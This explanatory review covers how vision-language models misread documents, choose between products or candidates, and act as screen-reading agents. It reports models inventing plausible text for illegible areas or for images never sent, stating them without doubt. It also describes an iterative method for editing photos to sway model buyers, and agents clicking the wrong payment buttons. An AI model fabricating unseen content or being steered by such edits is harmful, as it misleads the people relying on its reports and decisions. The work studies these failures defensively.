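When a traditional OCR program misreads a word, it often produces something like "lnv0ice", which a person or a spelling checker will notice. A VLM relies on the preceding words as well as the image, so it can produce a correctly spelled word that isn't on the page.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared both kinds of system on 175 pages of documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship, most of them typewritten, which survive as poor microfilm scans. They measured the character error rate (CER):

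CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the correct text

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | VLM | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 4 | VLM | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.9% | 20.9% |

Gardella and colleagues say that the VLMs consistently had lower error rates, but this is true only of some comparisons. Qwen 3.6's median error rate was much lower than DocTR's, but its mean was slightly higher because it transcribed most pages almost perfectly and failed badly on a few. Some VLM transcripts left out large parts of a page or repeated the same fragment until the output ended. An employee would probably notice either failure on an invoice.

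Other errors were much harder to notice. VLMs added people to lists of names even when the print was clear, and replaced names and countries with others, mostly in clearly legible passages. For an area with no readable text, most of the VLMs shown produced plausible words, although the standard prompt instructed them to mark unreadable text as illegible. Different models produced different words for the same area, which suggests that the words came from patterns learned in training. Gardella and colleagues did not count these errors, so the study does not establish how often they happen.

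CER barely registers such errors. If an invoice has 1,500 characters and the model turns 1,300 into 1,800, the CER is 1/1,500, or 0.07%.

VLMs differ less from traditional OCR in their errors on numbers. A wrong digit looks equally plausible from either, and a spelling checker can't find it. A VLM adds the risk of outputting a different supplier's name, or a complete amount where nothing was readable. It may also misread part numbers and account numbers, which don't form words, because it relies partly on which text is likely. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) observes that current models often fail on plausible-looking but meaningless words.

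In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often models invent characters when reading business documents. They made 400 test items by blurring or covering parts of identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. Models were supposed to transcribe the characters a person could still recognise and leave a space for the rest. GPT-4o scored 30.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6%. A small Qwen2.5-VL model that the team trained on such images scored 58.1%, with almost no loss on ordinary reading tests.

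The commercial models' low scores are poor evidence of how often they invent characters. GPT-4o scored 22.8% on the clear characters and 36.1% on the damaged ones, but a model that reads well and invents what it can't see would score higher on the clear ones. Something else must have lowered the scores, perhaps the answer format, which the trained model had been trained to use. The results also list identical figures for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, probably because of a copying error. The training result is still encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn to leave gaps for characters it can't read.

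### Ambiguous characters

People also use context to read unclear characters, so it isn't necessarily an error when a model does the same. *Shape vs. Context* (Haraguchi, 2026) compared 30 people with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Japanese characters ソ (so) and ン (n), which differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. The test images changed from one character to the other in 15 steps, in ten fonts.

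As the images approached ン, the rate at which people chose "n" rose smoothly to almost 100%. Gemini's rate also rose but levelled off below people's. GPT-5.1 moved back towards "so" on the final image, which was the clearest ン. Both models therefore made errors on isolated characters that people found easy.

Haraguchi then put a shape on which people had split about evenly into words such as ワイン ("wine"). About 390 people and both models chose a reading for the whole word. Given this shape alone, GPT-5.1 never chose "n" in ten attempts, but it mostly chose "n" in words that called for "n", so the word outweighed its reading of the shape. People also followed the word but chose "so" a few times, while Gemini chose "n" almost every time. In words that called for "so", GPT-5.1 leaned slightly towards "n", unless the word contained another clear example of either character.

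Both models use context, but not always the way people do. The experiment covers only one pair of characters and two models, with ten attempts per image. If the same behaviour extends to business documents, context will help a model read a common word on a smudged delivery note, but it will cause misreadings when a surname or product name differs from a common word by one stroke. A person typing in the form could make the same mistake.

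### When the image is missing

A model may also describe an image that it never received. In the Stanford study *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, number plates and handwritten notes. On average, frontier models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered as if they had an image, with no sign of doubt, in over 60% of cases.

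Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342. When asked to transcribe a note, it produced a reminder to check the milk's expiry date, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an apology.

GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every answer it did not flag counted as a mirage. An empty answer could therefore count as one, so the rate may overstate how often the models invented details.

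The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the team added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The companies' chat apps detected the missing image more often than their programming interfaces did, but not when the message included "Number of attachments: 1". A company's software normally uses the programming interface with a fixed prompt that assumes a document is attached, which may make the model less likely to detect that the document is missing.

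If an invoice fails to upload but the program still sends the model its usual request for the supplier, date and total, the model may return invented values for all three. A later check may catch the invented supplier, because it will probably not match any purchase order. An invented answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a safety certificate is signed, is harder to catch.

A trial of the system might not reveal the problem either. If 95% of the certificates in the trial are signed, a model that receives none of them and always answers "yes" will be right 95% of the time. Asadi and colleagues removed the images or video from six benchmarks and found that four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They recommend repeating evaluations without the images and comparing the results. Ordinary code can also confirm that a file is present before the program sends the request.

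Such code won't detect a file that is present but belongs to another invoice. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training for both cases. In 15 training runs on ten base models, the share of blank or wrong images that a model treated as valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped accepting blank images, and the remaining errors came from wrong images of the same general kind as the right one. The training also made the models decline some questions about valid images.

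### How many invoices contain an error

Suppose a model extracts 12 fields from each invoice and gets each field right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that an invoice contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114

or about 11%. For a firm with 10,000 invoices a month, that is about 1,140 faulty records.

Errors usually aren't independent, because the fields on an invoice share a scan and a layout. Qwen 3.6's errors on the Uruguayan documents also cluster by page, as its low median and high mean show. With 12 fields per invoice and a 1% error rate per field, the share of faulty invoices could be as low as 1%, if the model gets every field wrong on a few invoices, or as high as 12%, if no invoice has more than one error.

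In the following example, a tenth of the scans are poor, and the overall error rate is still 1% of fields.

| Scans | Share of invoices | Fields wrong | Invoices with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Poor | 10% | 9.1% | 68% |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 7.9% |

About 86% of the faulty invoices are poor scans, so a clerk who checked only the poor scans would find most of the faulty invoices. This works only if the firm can identify the poor scans and most errors occur in them. Such a check would miss most of the changed names that Gardella and colleagues found in legible text.

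Errors can also cluster by supplier. If a model mistakes the order number for the invoice number on one supplier's template, it will probably do so every month. If that supplier sends 1% of the firm's invoices, a random sample of 50 invoices has about a 60% chance of including none from that supplier.

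## Choosing candidates and products

A choice between two job candidates or two sofas usually has no correct answer, unlike an invoice total, which a clerk can check against the page. Researchers therefore measure whether the choice changes when the options are presented differently. Most published experiments give photographs to a VLM or résumés to a language model as text.

### Editing photographs to win a choice

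*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) showed nine models pairs of images and asked which product to buy, house to choose, hotel to book or candidate to hire. Each task started from 100 images. The products came from an Amazon dataset, the houses had similar prices, and the pictures of candidates were computer-generated.

The team made two edited versions of each image. For one, an image-editing model made a single edit, following a general instruction to make the image more appealing while keeping the thing itself unchanged. For the other, the team kept editing in a loop. Its own method, called CVPO, works like this:

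1. The editing model makes two different versions of the image.
2. Three judges, all of them Gemini 3 Flash with differently worded instructions, compare the versions in both orders. A vote counts only if the judge picks the same version both times. The judge also describes what would have made the losing version win.
3. A language model turns these comments into three new editing instructions, and the editing model carries them out.
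4. The new versions compete, and the best one replaces the loser.
5. The loop repeats until the votes split about evenly, with a minimum of 10 rounds and a maximum of 30. It took 17.4 rounds on average.

The team also adapted two existing methods. Visual Feedback Descent (VFD) keeps the best version so far and tests one new version against it at a time. VisualTextGrad (VTG) follows a critic's written comments without comparing versions against each other.

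In the final test, the models compared versions of different images, so an edited chair competed with a different chair. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and the team discarded the pairs where the model's choice depended on the order. The table gives the probability that each version of the CVPO images won a comparison, averaged over its opponents. A version with no advantage would score 0.50.

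| Chooser | Original | One edit | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| People | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Across tasks and methods, a single edit raised the probability of being chosen by about 0.2 to 0.4. CVPO and VFD often added another 0.1 to 0.3, while VTG sometimes added very little. Only Gemini 3 Flash acted as a judge while the edits were being made, but they also worked on the other eight models. A seller could therefore influence a buyer's model without knowing which model it was.

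The seller would not need to run the loop either. Cherep and colleagues summarised the changes CVPO had made in each task and put them into a single editing instruction. On 20 new images per task, this instruction did significantly better than the general one in three of the four tasks. The exception was products, probably because an edit that suits a backpack may not suit a bed.

The models saw only the two images and the task instructions. Without prices, reviews or specifications, they could choose only by appearance. Web agents usually see those details next to the photograph, and a large shift without them doesn't show that a better photograph would outweigh a lower price.

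### People also chose the edited images

Cherep and colleagues ran three choice experiments with 154 people in total. In the experiment that matches the table, 64 people made 30 choices each. They chose original images with a probability of about 0.30 and optimised images with one of 0.62 to 0.68, depending on the method.

For the CVPO images, the difference between original and optimised was 0.37 for people, 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.35 for GPT-5.2 and 0.51 for Qwen3-VL. The models' figures are probably inflated because they exclude choices that changed with the order of the images. The paper describes no such filter for the human choices. Suppose a model picks the edited image in 55 of 100 pairs and the original in 20, whatever the order, and its choice depends on the order in the other 25. After discarding those 25, the edited image wins 55 of 75 comparisons, or 73%. A business that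 asked only once per pair, in a random order, would see it win about 67.5%.

The main result is therefore poor evidence of a weakness specific to models. The people in this experiment weren't robust either, and a firm that replaced the model with a human buyer might see much the same shift. The paper's warning is still reasonable: it may be a serious mistake to assume a model is robust enough to trust with decisions because it performs like a human.

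A second experiment gives better evidence of a difference between models and people, because every option had already been optimised. It compared the optimised images from the three methods with each other.

| Chooser | VTG | VFD | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| People | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

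All nine models clearly disfavoured the VTG images, while people showed no significant preference. The 50 participants made 1,600 choices, enough to detect a preference as strong as Qwen3-VL's but not a small one. VFD and CVPO both keep the versions that a VLM judge prefers, so they may have found details that appeal to VLMs but not to people. People and models both seem to prefer polished images to plain ones, but they disagree about which polished image is best.

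Delegating choices to a model can also concentrate the effect. When people in the first experiment chose directly between an original image and an optimised one, they picked the optimised one about 74% of the time, according to the team's regression figures. At that rate, about 260 of 1,000 people choosing for themselves would still pick the item with the original image. If all 1,000 delegated the choice to one model that consistently preferred the optimised image, the item with the original image would never be chosen.

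### More than presentation changed

Cherep and colleagues' summaries of the edits show that many changed the thing being shown as well as its visual presentation, although they describe the edits as changing only the presentation.

| Task | Changes to the photograph | Changes to what it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Warmer light and colours | Velvet armchairs, marble tables, fireplaces, skyline views |
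| Houses | Dusk instead of daylight | Pools, outdoor kitchens, new siding, power lines removed |
| Candidates | Closer crop, office background | Business suits, glasses, smiles |
| Products | Furnished settings, directional shadows | Visible contents, altered materials, added logos |

A traveller may reasonably prefer a hotel with a fireplace, and a pool is a relevant reason for a model to pick a house. If the pool doesn't exist, the seller's photo is misleading, but the model's choice was sound given the photo. Picking a house because its photo was taken at dusk would be a better example of a failure of style invariance. The experiment combines both kinds of edit, so it can't show how much of the shift came from lighting and how much from the pool. The single editing instruction also applied all the changes for a task together.

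Cherep and colleagues checked whether the edits had preserved identity by asking people to match each original picture with its optimised version. For 11 of the 400 pairs, ten of which showed job candidates, both people who tried got the match wrong. Most things therefore remained recognisable, but a house can be recognisable even after an edit adds a pool, so the test doesn't rule out changes of substance. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance can be fuzzy, and that added amenities may make a choice partly rational.

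The hiring task is the furthest from a real decision, because the models chose between two pictures of people who don't exist and saw no résumé, job history or qualifications. The optimised versions replaced casual or athletic clothes with suits and put the person in an office. People also reacted strongly to these edits, choosing the original portraits with a probability of only 0.14 to 0.19, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for the original product photographs. The result is relevant to an employer whose system sees profile photos, but the task didn't test whether the font or layout of a résumé affects its ranking.

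### Making the two images more alike

Cherep and colleagues also tested a defence called image normalisation. Before the choice, an image-editing model receives both pictures and evens out visual properties that don't matter for the task, such as lighting or background. The team ran this step either once or three times.

The models chose more evenly after three passes than after one, but they still picked the optimised images more often. A separate group of 40 people also chose between images after three passes. The rates below come from the regression figures and show how often people picked the optimised image over the original.

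| Task | No normalisation | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 72% | 57% |
| Houses | 76% | 57% |
| Candidates | 83% | 58% |
| Products | 66% | 50% |

Normalisation also made the models' choices depend more often on which image came first, as one would expect if the images became so similar that little else separated them. If a business asks the model only once, normalisation replaces a preference for the edited picture with a preference for a position on the list. The business could ask again with the order reversed and treat a changed answer as a tie, but it would then need another way to choose.

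Normalisation defends the model partly by changing the unedited image. In the team's similarity measurements, it moved optimised images back towards their originals, but it also gave unedited images some of the optimised image's properties. The model may then choose between two pictures that both misrepresent what is for sale. If one hotel really has better furniture, making the rooms look more alike could hide a good reason to book it.

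### The same qualifications in another form

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether the form of a résumé affects its ranking when the qualifications stay the same. The six models received text, not images, so the study applies to pipelines that extract text from a résumé before a language model scores it. It didn't test how a VLM would respond to an image of the page.

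Using a US database of occupations, they wrote profiles of six invented candidates for each of 17 jobs: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. A program then produced five forms of each résumé:

- the original, with bullet points
- a wordier version that repeated the same facts
- a version in paragraphs
- a version in the polished style of AI-written prose
- a version with the misplaced lines and other artefacts that text extraction can cause

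Automatic checks rejected any version that lost a required fact or added a relevant skill, which left 505 of 510 résumés.

The models scored one résumé at a time, and the program ranked two candidates i and j by their scores s:

D(i, j) = sign(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The result, D, is +1 if candidate i scores higher, −1 if candidate j does and 0 if they tie. The flip rate is the share of 1,000 comparisons in which D changed after both résumés were converted from the original form to the same new form. The team also measured validity, the share of pairs with a known stronger candidate in which that candidate scored higher.

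| Model | Validity (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4 | 41.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1 | 31.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1 | 28.5 |

These rates are high, but a flip can be a broken tie rather than a reversal. If two candidates both score 7 in the original form and then score 7 and 6 in paragraph form, D changes from 0 to +1 and counts as a flip. Six candidates make 15 pairs per job, and three of those pairs are equally qualified by design. A tie would therefore be the right answer in about a fifth of the comparisons, and a one-point change in one score would break it. Chen and Xiao describe Llama-3.1-8B as reversing 29.6% of decisions, but their measure doesn't separate reversals from broken ties. A flip can also correct a mistake in the original decision.

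Some of the instability comes from weak models. Ranking every pair at random would give a validity and a flip rate of 50%, and Gemma-2-2B did only slightly better on both. All six models tested are small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters. Chen and Xiao do not report a flip rate for scoring the same résumé twice, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some flips.

The test could also understate the problem. It always changed both candidates' résumés to the same new format, so a penalty that applied equally to every résumé written in paragraphs would cancel out. In a real pool, one applicant may use bullet points and another a template whose text extracts badly, so a formatting penalty would fall on only one of them.

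### Layout artefacts

Chen and Xiao published only one breakdown of flip rates by form, for Qwen2.5-7B. Layout artefacts from extraction had the highest flip rate at 47.2%, followed by AI polish at 40.4%, paragraphs at 38.0% and extra wording at 25.2%. Chen and Xiao call the breakdown illustrative because it covers a single model, and that model did not clearly outperform simple keyword matching at finding the stronger candidate. The breakdown therefore doesn't establish that layout is the worst problem in general.

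*Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that layout affects what a screening system receives. It describes the résumé reader in Alibaba's hiring system and reports that about 20% of résumés had several columns or another layout that breaks the usual reading order. If a program reads straight across a page with columns, it may join each line of a job description to a line from the skills list beside it. A sentence about managing a warehouse could then come out with "fluent in Spanish" in the middle.

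Alibaba's system extracts the text stored in each PDF and uses OCR on any areas that are images. Another model then finds the main blocks of the page and puts them in reading order, and a small language model extracts the details. When Zhu and colleagues switched off the reordering, accuracy on long passages such as job descriptions fell from 85.8% to 75.8%, while accuracy on employer names, school names and job titles barely changed, from 95.2% to 95.0%. A recruiter who spot-checked only employers and job titles would probably miss the drop.

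As in other text-based designs, the applicant's choice of template can affect the result even though colour and font should hardly matter.

### Larger models and relevant facts

The high flip rates may not apply to the models that a large employer would buy. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of text résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs, and larger, newer models generally did better than small ones.

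The same models were less reliable when the candidates were equally qualified. Castleman and colleagues made a reworded copy of a résumé with the same qualifications, then added different signals of race or gender to the two versions. A sound screener should abstain when allowed to, but the models often picked one of the candidates. Because the demographic signals also differed, the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording. But the results suggest that a model can rank clearly unequal candidates well and still use something irrelevant to separate close ones, such as those on either side of a shortlist's cut-off.

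In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) measured how much writing style affects the scores that newer models give. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and letters by the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the CVs, the largest average advantage for any writing model fell to 0.12 points.

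Even the smaller effect could change who is shortlisted. Pagan and colleagues gave 25 strong candidates letters from one model and 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst combination, the letters caused about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates to lose their place on the shortlist. This is an upper estimate, because real applicants would use a mixture of models. The models' letters differed in wording, so the experiment tests the effect of writing style rather than page appearance.

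The drop from 0.45 to 0.12 suggests that superficial features influence a model most when it has little other information, as in *Visual Persuasion*. Adding a price and a specification to each product might therefore considerably shrink the advantage of an edited photograph, but Cherep and colleagues did not test this.

### Résumés as images

No published experiment appears to have measured how a VLM's ranking of candidates changes when only the font, colour or layout of a résumé image is different.

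The closest direct test, *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), concerns photos. It uses 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, based on US population statistics. Four VLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, scored each candidate's suitability from 0 to 100 using images of the résumés with and without a computer-generated profile photo.

The team estimated the direct effect of gender on the score:

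direct effect = E[Y(man, W(woman))] − E[Y(woman)]

Here Y is the score, E is the average, and W(woman) is the qualifications, name and address the candidate would have as a woman. The formula gives the average change in score if the candidate were a man but kept those details. Adding a photo noticeably increased the size of this effect in 8 of 20 combinations of model and occupation.

Yu and colleagues' method is supposed to count the influence of gender and race through the name separately from their direct effect, but it probably doesn't separate the two completely. Across their tests of both traits, they also found a direct effect in 49 of 80 cases without a photo, where a model could infer gender or race only from other details on the page, such as the name. Comparing results with and without a photo is more informative than the size of either estimate, although the generated photos may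 also have differed in hairstyle or glasses.

*Blinded by Context* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) found that social media images swayed models' ratings of hypothetical applicants more than irrelevant text did. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested seven models with more than 900 face images in 91 scenarios and found that a person's attractiveness affected the models' decisions.

If a pipeline sends a job application to the model as an image, the applicant's photo may introduce discrimination that the employer has a legal duty to prevent. Passing on only the extracted text, or removing the photo before scoring, would prevent the model from using the photo, but it could still infer gender or race from a name.

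## Agents that work from screenshots

In the hiring and shopping experiments, the model only named its choice, and a person or another program would have had to act on it. A software agent also carries out its choices by clicking and typing in a website or program, so the appearance of the screen can affect every step of a task.

### From screenshot to click

An agent repeats three steps until it judges the task finished or reaches a limit:

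1. **Observe.** Software takes a screenshot and gives it to the model, together with the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps.
2. **Ground.** The model decides what to do next and finds the place on the screen, such as the centre of an "Approve" button.
3. **Act.** A program clicks there or types some text, and the screen changes.

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, describe this loop as a function. (A GUI is a graphical user interface, the windows and buttons of ordinary software.) If I is the instruction, o a screenshot and a an action, then leaving out the model's written reasoning, the action at step t is

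aₜ = f(I, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

A wrong click takes effect immediately, whereas someone can check an answer before relying on it. The click may pay the wrong supplier or send an unfinished message. The next screenshot then shows the changed screen, so the agent's later decisions start from a state the user never wanted. An agent can usually recover from opening the wrong menu, but it may not be able to reverse a bank transfer.

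Small error rates compound over the clicks in a task, as they do over the fields on an invoice. If an agent gets each click right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete a ten-click task without a mistake in 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of attempts. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better.

Some agents receive only screenshots, while others also receive a list of the interface's elements, such as buttons, links and text fields. A web page's code provides this list, and Android can supply a similar one for an app. The model can then choose "element 14" instead of a pair of coordinates, and other software locates it. Zooming out or switching to dark mode leaves most of the list unchanged, so having it should make an agent less sensitive to appearance. However, the list can include elements that are hidden on the screen, and it isn't available for programs the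 agent reaches through a remote desktop, which transmits only an image.

### Which items attract clicks

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, measured how the look of an item on a web page affects an agent's choice. They saved pages from five sites: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news articles on NPR. On each page they took the first item as the target and changed only its styling or position, never its words. There were 48 variants, covering background colour, text colour, font, type size, card size, blur and place on the page. (A card is the box that holds an item's picture, title and price.)

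They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and OpenAI's commercial computer-using agent. Each agent worked from screenshots, could scroll, and had to find the best item on the page. They ran every variant 50 times and recorded how often the agent clicked the target. The table gives these click rates in per cent, averaged over the five sites.

| Agent | Original page | Best background colour | Moved to the end of the list | Moved to a sidebar |
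|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 25.6 | 36.3 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0 | 61.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28.0 | 77.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI's agent | 36.4 | 49.6 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

The third column shows each agent's best result, so it overstates the effect of a typical colour. The average gain across seven background colours was 11.7 percentage points. Enlarging the card to 1.5 times its normal size raised Qwen3-VL's click rate from 32% to 68%.

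Strong backgrounds and larger cards did not always attract more clicks, although Yu and colleagues say they do so "consistently". UI-TARS clicked the target more often when the target's card was smaller than normal (33.0%), and GLM's click rate fell to 6.0% with one purple background. GLM may have had trouble reading the dark text on that purple, because the contrast ratio is only about 3 to 1. However, OpenAI's agent clicked the purple card more often than the original.

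Position probably matters partly because agents stop scrolling early. OpenAI's agent mentioned the target in its written reasoning in 64.8% of runs on the original page, but in only 14.8% when the target came last. An agent may therefore choose a hotel without ever comparing it with those at the bottom of the page. On the Booking page, even moving the target to the middle of the list reduced UI-TARS's click rate from 18% to zero.

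Font and text colour had no consistent effect across the agents, but setting the target's text in Arial raised GLM's click rate from 28% to 56% and cut Qwen3-VL's from 32% to 10%. These changes largely cancel in an average over agents, but a company usually runs one agent and would get the full effect. The shape of the letters may not be the cause, because a new font can also change the line breaks and the height of a card.

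Smaller differences may be chance. Most of the sites already used nearly black text, yet changing it to a slightly different near-black raised Qwen3-VL's click rate from 32% to 40%. A shift of that size is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, and the rise when OpenAI's agent saw the target's text in red was even smaller, from 36.4% to 42.0%. Larger type had a more consistent effect, with all four agents clicking more often when the text was 22 or 24 pixels high.

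Blur reduced clicks most when it affected the text. Blurring the whole card by one pixel cut the click rate of OpenAI's agent from 36.4% to 6.4%, while blurring only the product picture made little difference to most agents. The team concludes that agents depend mainly on a card's text. Qwen3-VL was an exception, and its click rate fell to 6% when only the picture was blurred by one pixel.

The paper compares the agents with people, who also tend to notice large, colourful items near the top of a page. No people took part in this experiment, so the comparison relies on earlier research and doesn't establish whether human buyers would have changed their choices as often as the agents did.

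### Coloured words and coloured cards

The three main experiments on text colour differ in what they coloured and measured, so the weak results for text colour do not necessarily contradict the AIST experiments, in which colouring a few words changed some models' judgement of a sentence.

| Experiment | What had colour | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ide and colleagues | The positive or the negative words in a text | Sentiment label | Clear shift on short sentences in two of four models |
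| van Sprang and colleagues | A whole exam question | Correct answers | No general gain or loss |
| Yu and colleagues | All the text of one item on a page | Clicks on that item | No consistent effect |

Only the AIST team coloured some words of a passage and left the rest black. In the web experiment, the target's title, price and rating all changed colour together, so "excellent" never stood out from "noisy fan" in the same description. Clicks are also a less sensitive measure than sentiment labels. An agent might judge a red hotel description slightly less favourably and still click it because it has the best price, whereas a slight shift in judgement can change the label on a mixed review. The AIST team also tested Qwen2-VL, while the web team tested its successor, Qwen3-VL. The web results therefore don't show whether coloured words inside a review or a CV would change a current model's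 judgement.

Salience explains the effect of background colour better than colour associations do, at least for cards. The AIST experiments left open which of the two was responsible. If agents associated green with approval and red with danger, a green card should gain clicks and a red one should lose them. But GLM clicked the target in 77% of runs with a green background and 66% with a red one, compared with 28% for the original page. OpenAI's agent clicked more often with orange, blue, yellow, purple and pink. Text colour may have had so little effect because coloured letters cover far less of the screen than a coloured background does.

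### Zoom, style and small type

The web study tested which item an agent prefers. Wang and colleagues instead tested whether a model can find an element that it has already been told to click. They took 390 steps from recorded tasks on real websites and rendered each page in four ways:

- the original page
- a new visual style, with different themes and a shuffled order of buttons
- the page at 70% zoom
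- smaller text, at 80% of its size but no less than 11 pixels

Each instruction came in two forms. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one describes where it is, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, share a base model and differ only in later training. A click counted as a hit if it fell inside the target's box. The table gives hit rates in per cent, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

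| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |

Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.9 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 tests. The new style caused a significant drop in only one test, and smaller text caused none. The wording of the instruction made a much larger difference than any of these changes. UI-TARS-1.5 hit 91% of the targets that the instruction named but 35% of those it described by position.

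Average accuracy hides many changed clicks, as it did in the comparison of text and images. The new style changed 698 of 4,680 outcomes (15%), with 378 hits becoming misses and 320 misses becoming hits. A company that looked only at average accuracy would think that a website's redesign had hardly affected the agent. Zoom changed 726 outcomes, of which 485 became worse and 241 became better. The paper doesn't report how often outcomes change when the same screenshot is run twice, so ordinary variation may account for some of these changes.

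Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call the white rectangle problem. A spreadsheet's formula bar and a browser's search bar are both white rectangles near the top of the screen, so a model that identifies elements by shape, colour and position can confuse them even though they do different jobs. For the zoom result, they argue that the models have learned where elements usually are at normal size. This explanation is supported by some clicks that landed where the target had been before the page shrank.

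A simpler contributing cause may be that every button is smaller at 70% zoom, so a slightly off-centre click is more likely to miss. The experiment doesn't show whether the model looks in the wrong place or looks in the right place but aims imprecisely. Trouble reading small letters is a less likely explanation, since shrinking the text alone did no significant harm, although that change was milder than the zoom.

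Training UI-TARS-1.5 on altered pages that included new styles, small text and zoom didn't help. The training used 6,500 examples and then about 25,000, and the larger set made the model worse on both this test and a standard one. The training adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so a more thorough method might succeed. The test also covered only three small, closely related models and none of the leading commercial agents.

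*AppAgent-Claw* (2026) describes a tool that replays recorded tasks in desktop and phone software, with three methods for finding each element on the screen. The first method compares the screen with saved image templates. It found 74.4% of the elements on ordinary screens but none in dark mode, which changes the screen's colours. The other two methods took over, and all nine test runs still succeeded. The test covered only three short tasks, but it suggests that an agent can still work when one visual cue is lost completely if it has another way to find its target.

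### An accounts screen at 70% zoom

Suppose an agent pays approved invoices in a web-based accounts program. The invoices are in a table with rows 40 pixels high, and each row has a "Pay" button as tall as the row. The first row is centred 300 pixels below the top of the page, so the third is centred at 380 pixels. The agent is told to pay the third invoice.

An employee then sets the browser to 70% zoom to fit more rows on the screen. The table still fills the width of the window, so the buttons stay in roughly the same column, but the rows are now 28 pixels high and the first is centred at 210.

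| Row | Height on the page at 100% zoom (pixels from the top) | Height on the page at 70% zoom (pixels from the top) |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 360 to 400 | 252 to 280 |
| Fourth | 400 to 440 | 280 to 308 |
| Seventh | 520 to 560 | 364 to 392 |

If the agent clicks where the third row used to be, at 380, it pays the seventh invoice. If it finds the correct row but clicks 16 pixels below the centre, the click lands at 282 and pays the fourth invoice. At normal size, the same error would have landed at 396 and still hit the right button. These two errors correspond to the two explanations for the zoom result, and the firm can't tell from the payment alone which one applies.

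The hit rates above give a rough idea of the risk over a whole task. With direct instructions, GTA1's rate fell from 92.8% to 89.2%. Again assuming independent errors, the chance of getting ten clicks in a row right falls from 47% to 32%. Many misses would land on empty space and do nothing, so the agent could try again. Misses are more dangerous in a dense table of identical buttons, where they are likely to press another working button. If that button pays the wrong supplier, the program will confirm the payment just as it would for the right one.

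### Interruptions and structured input

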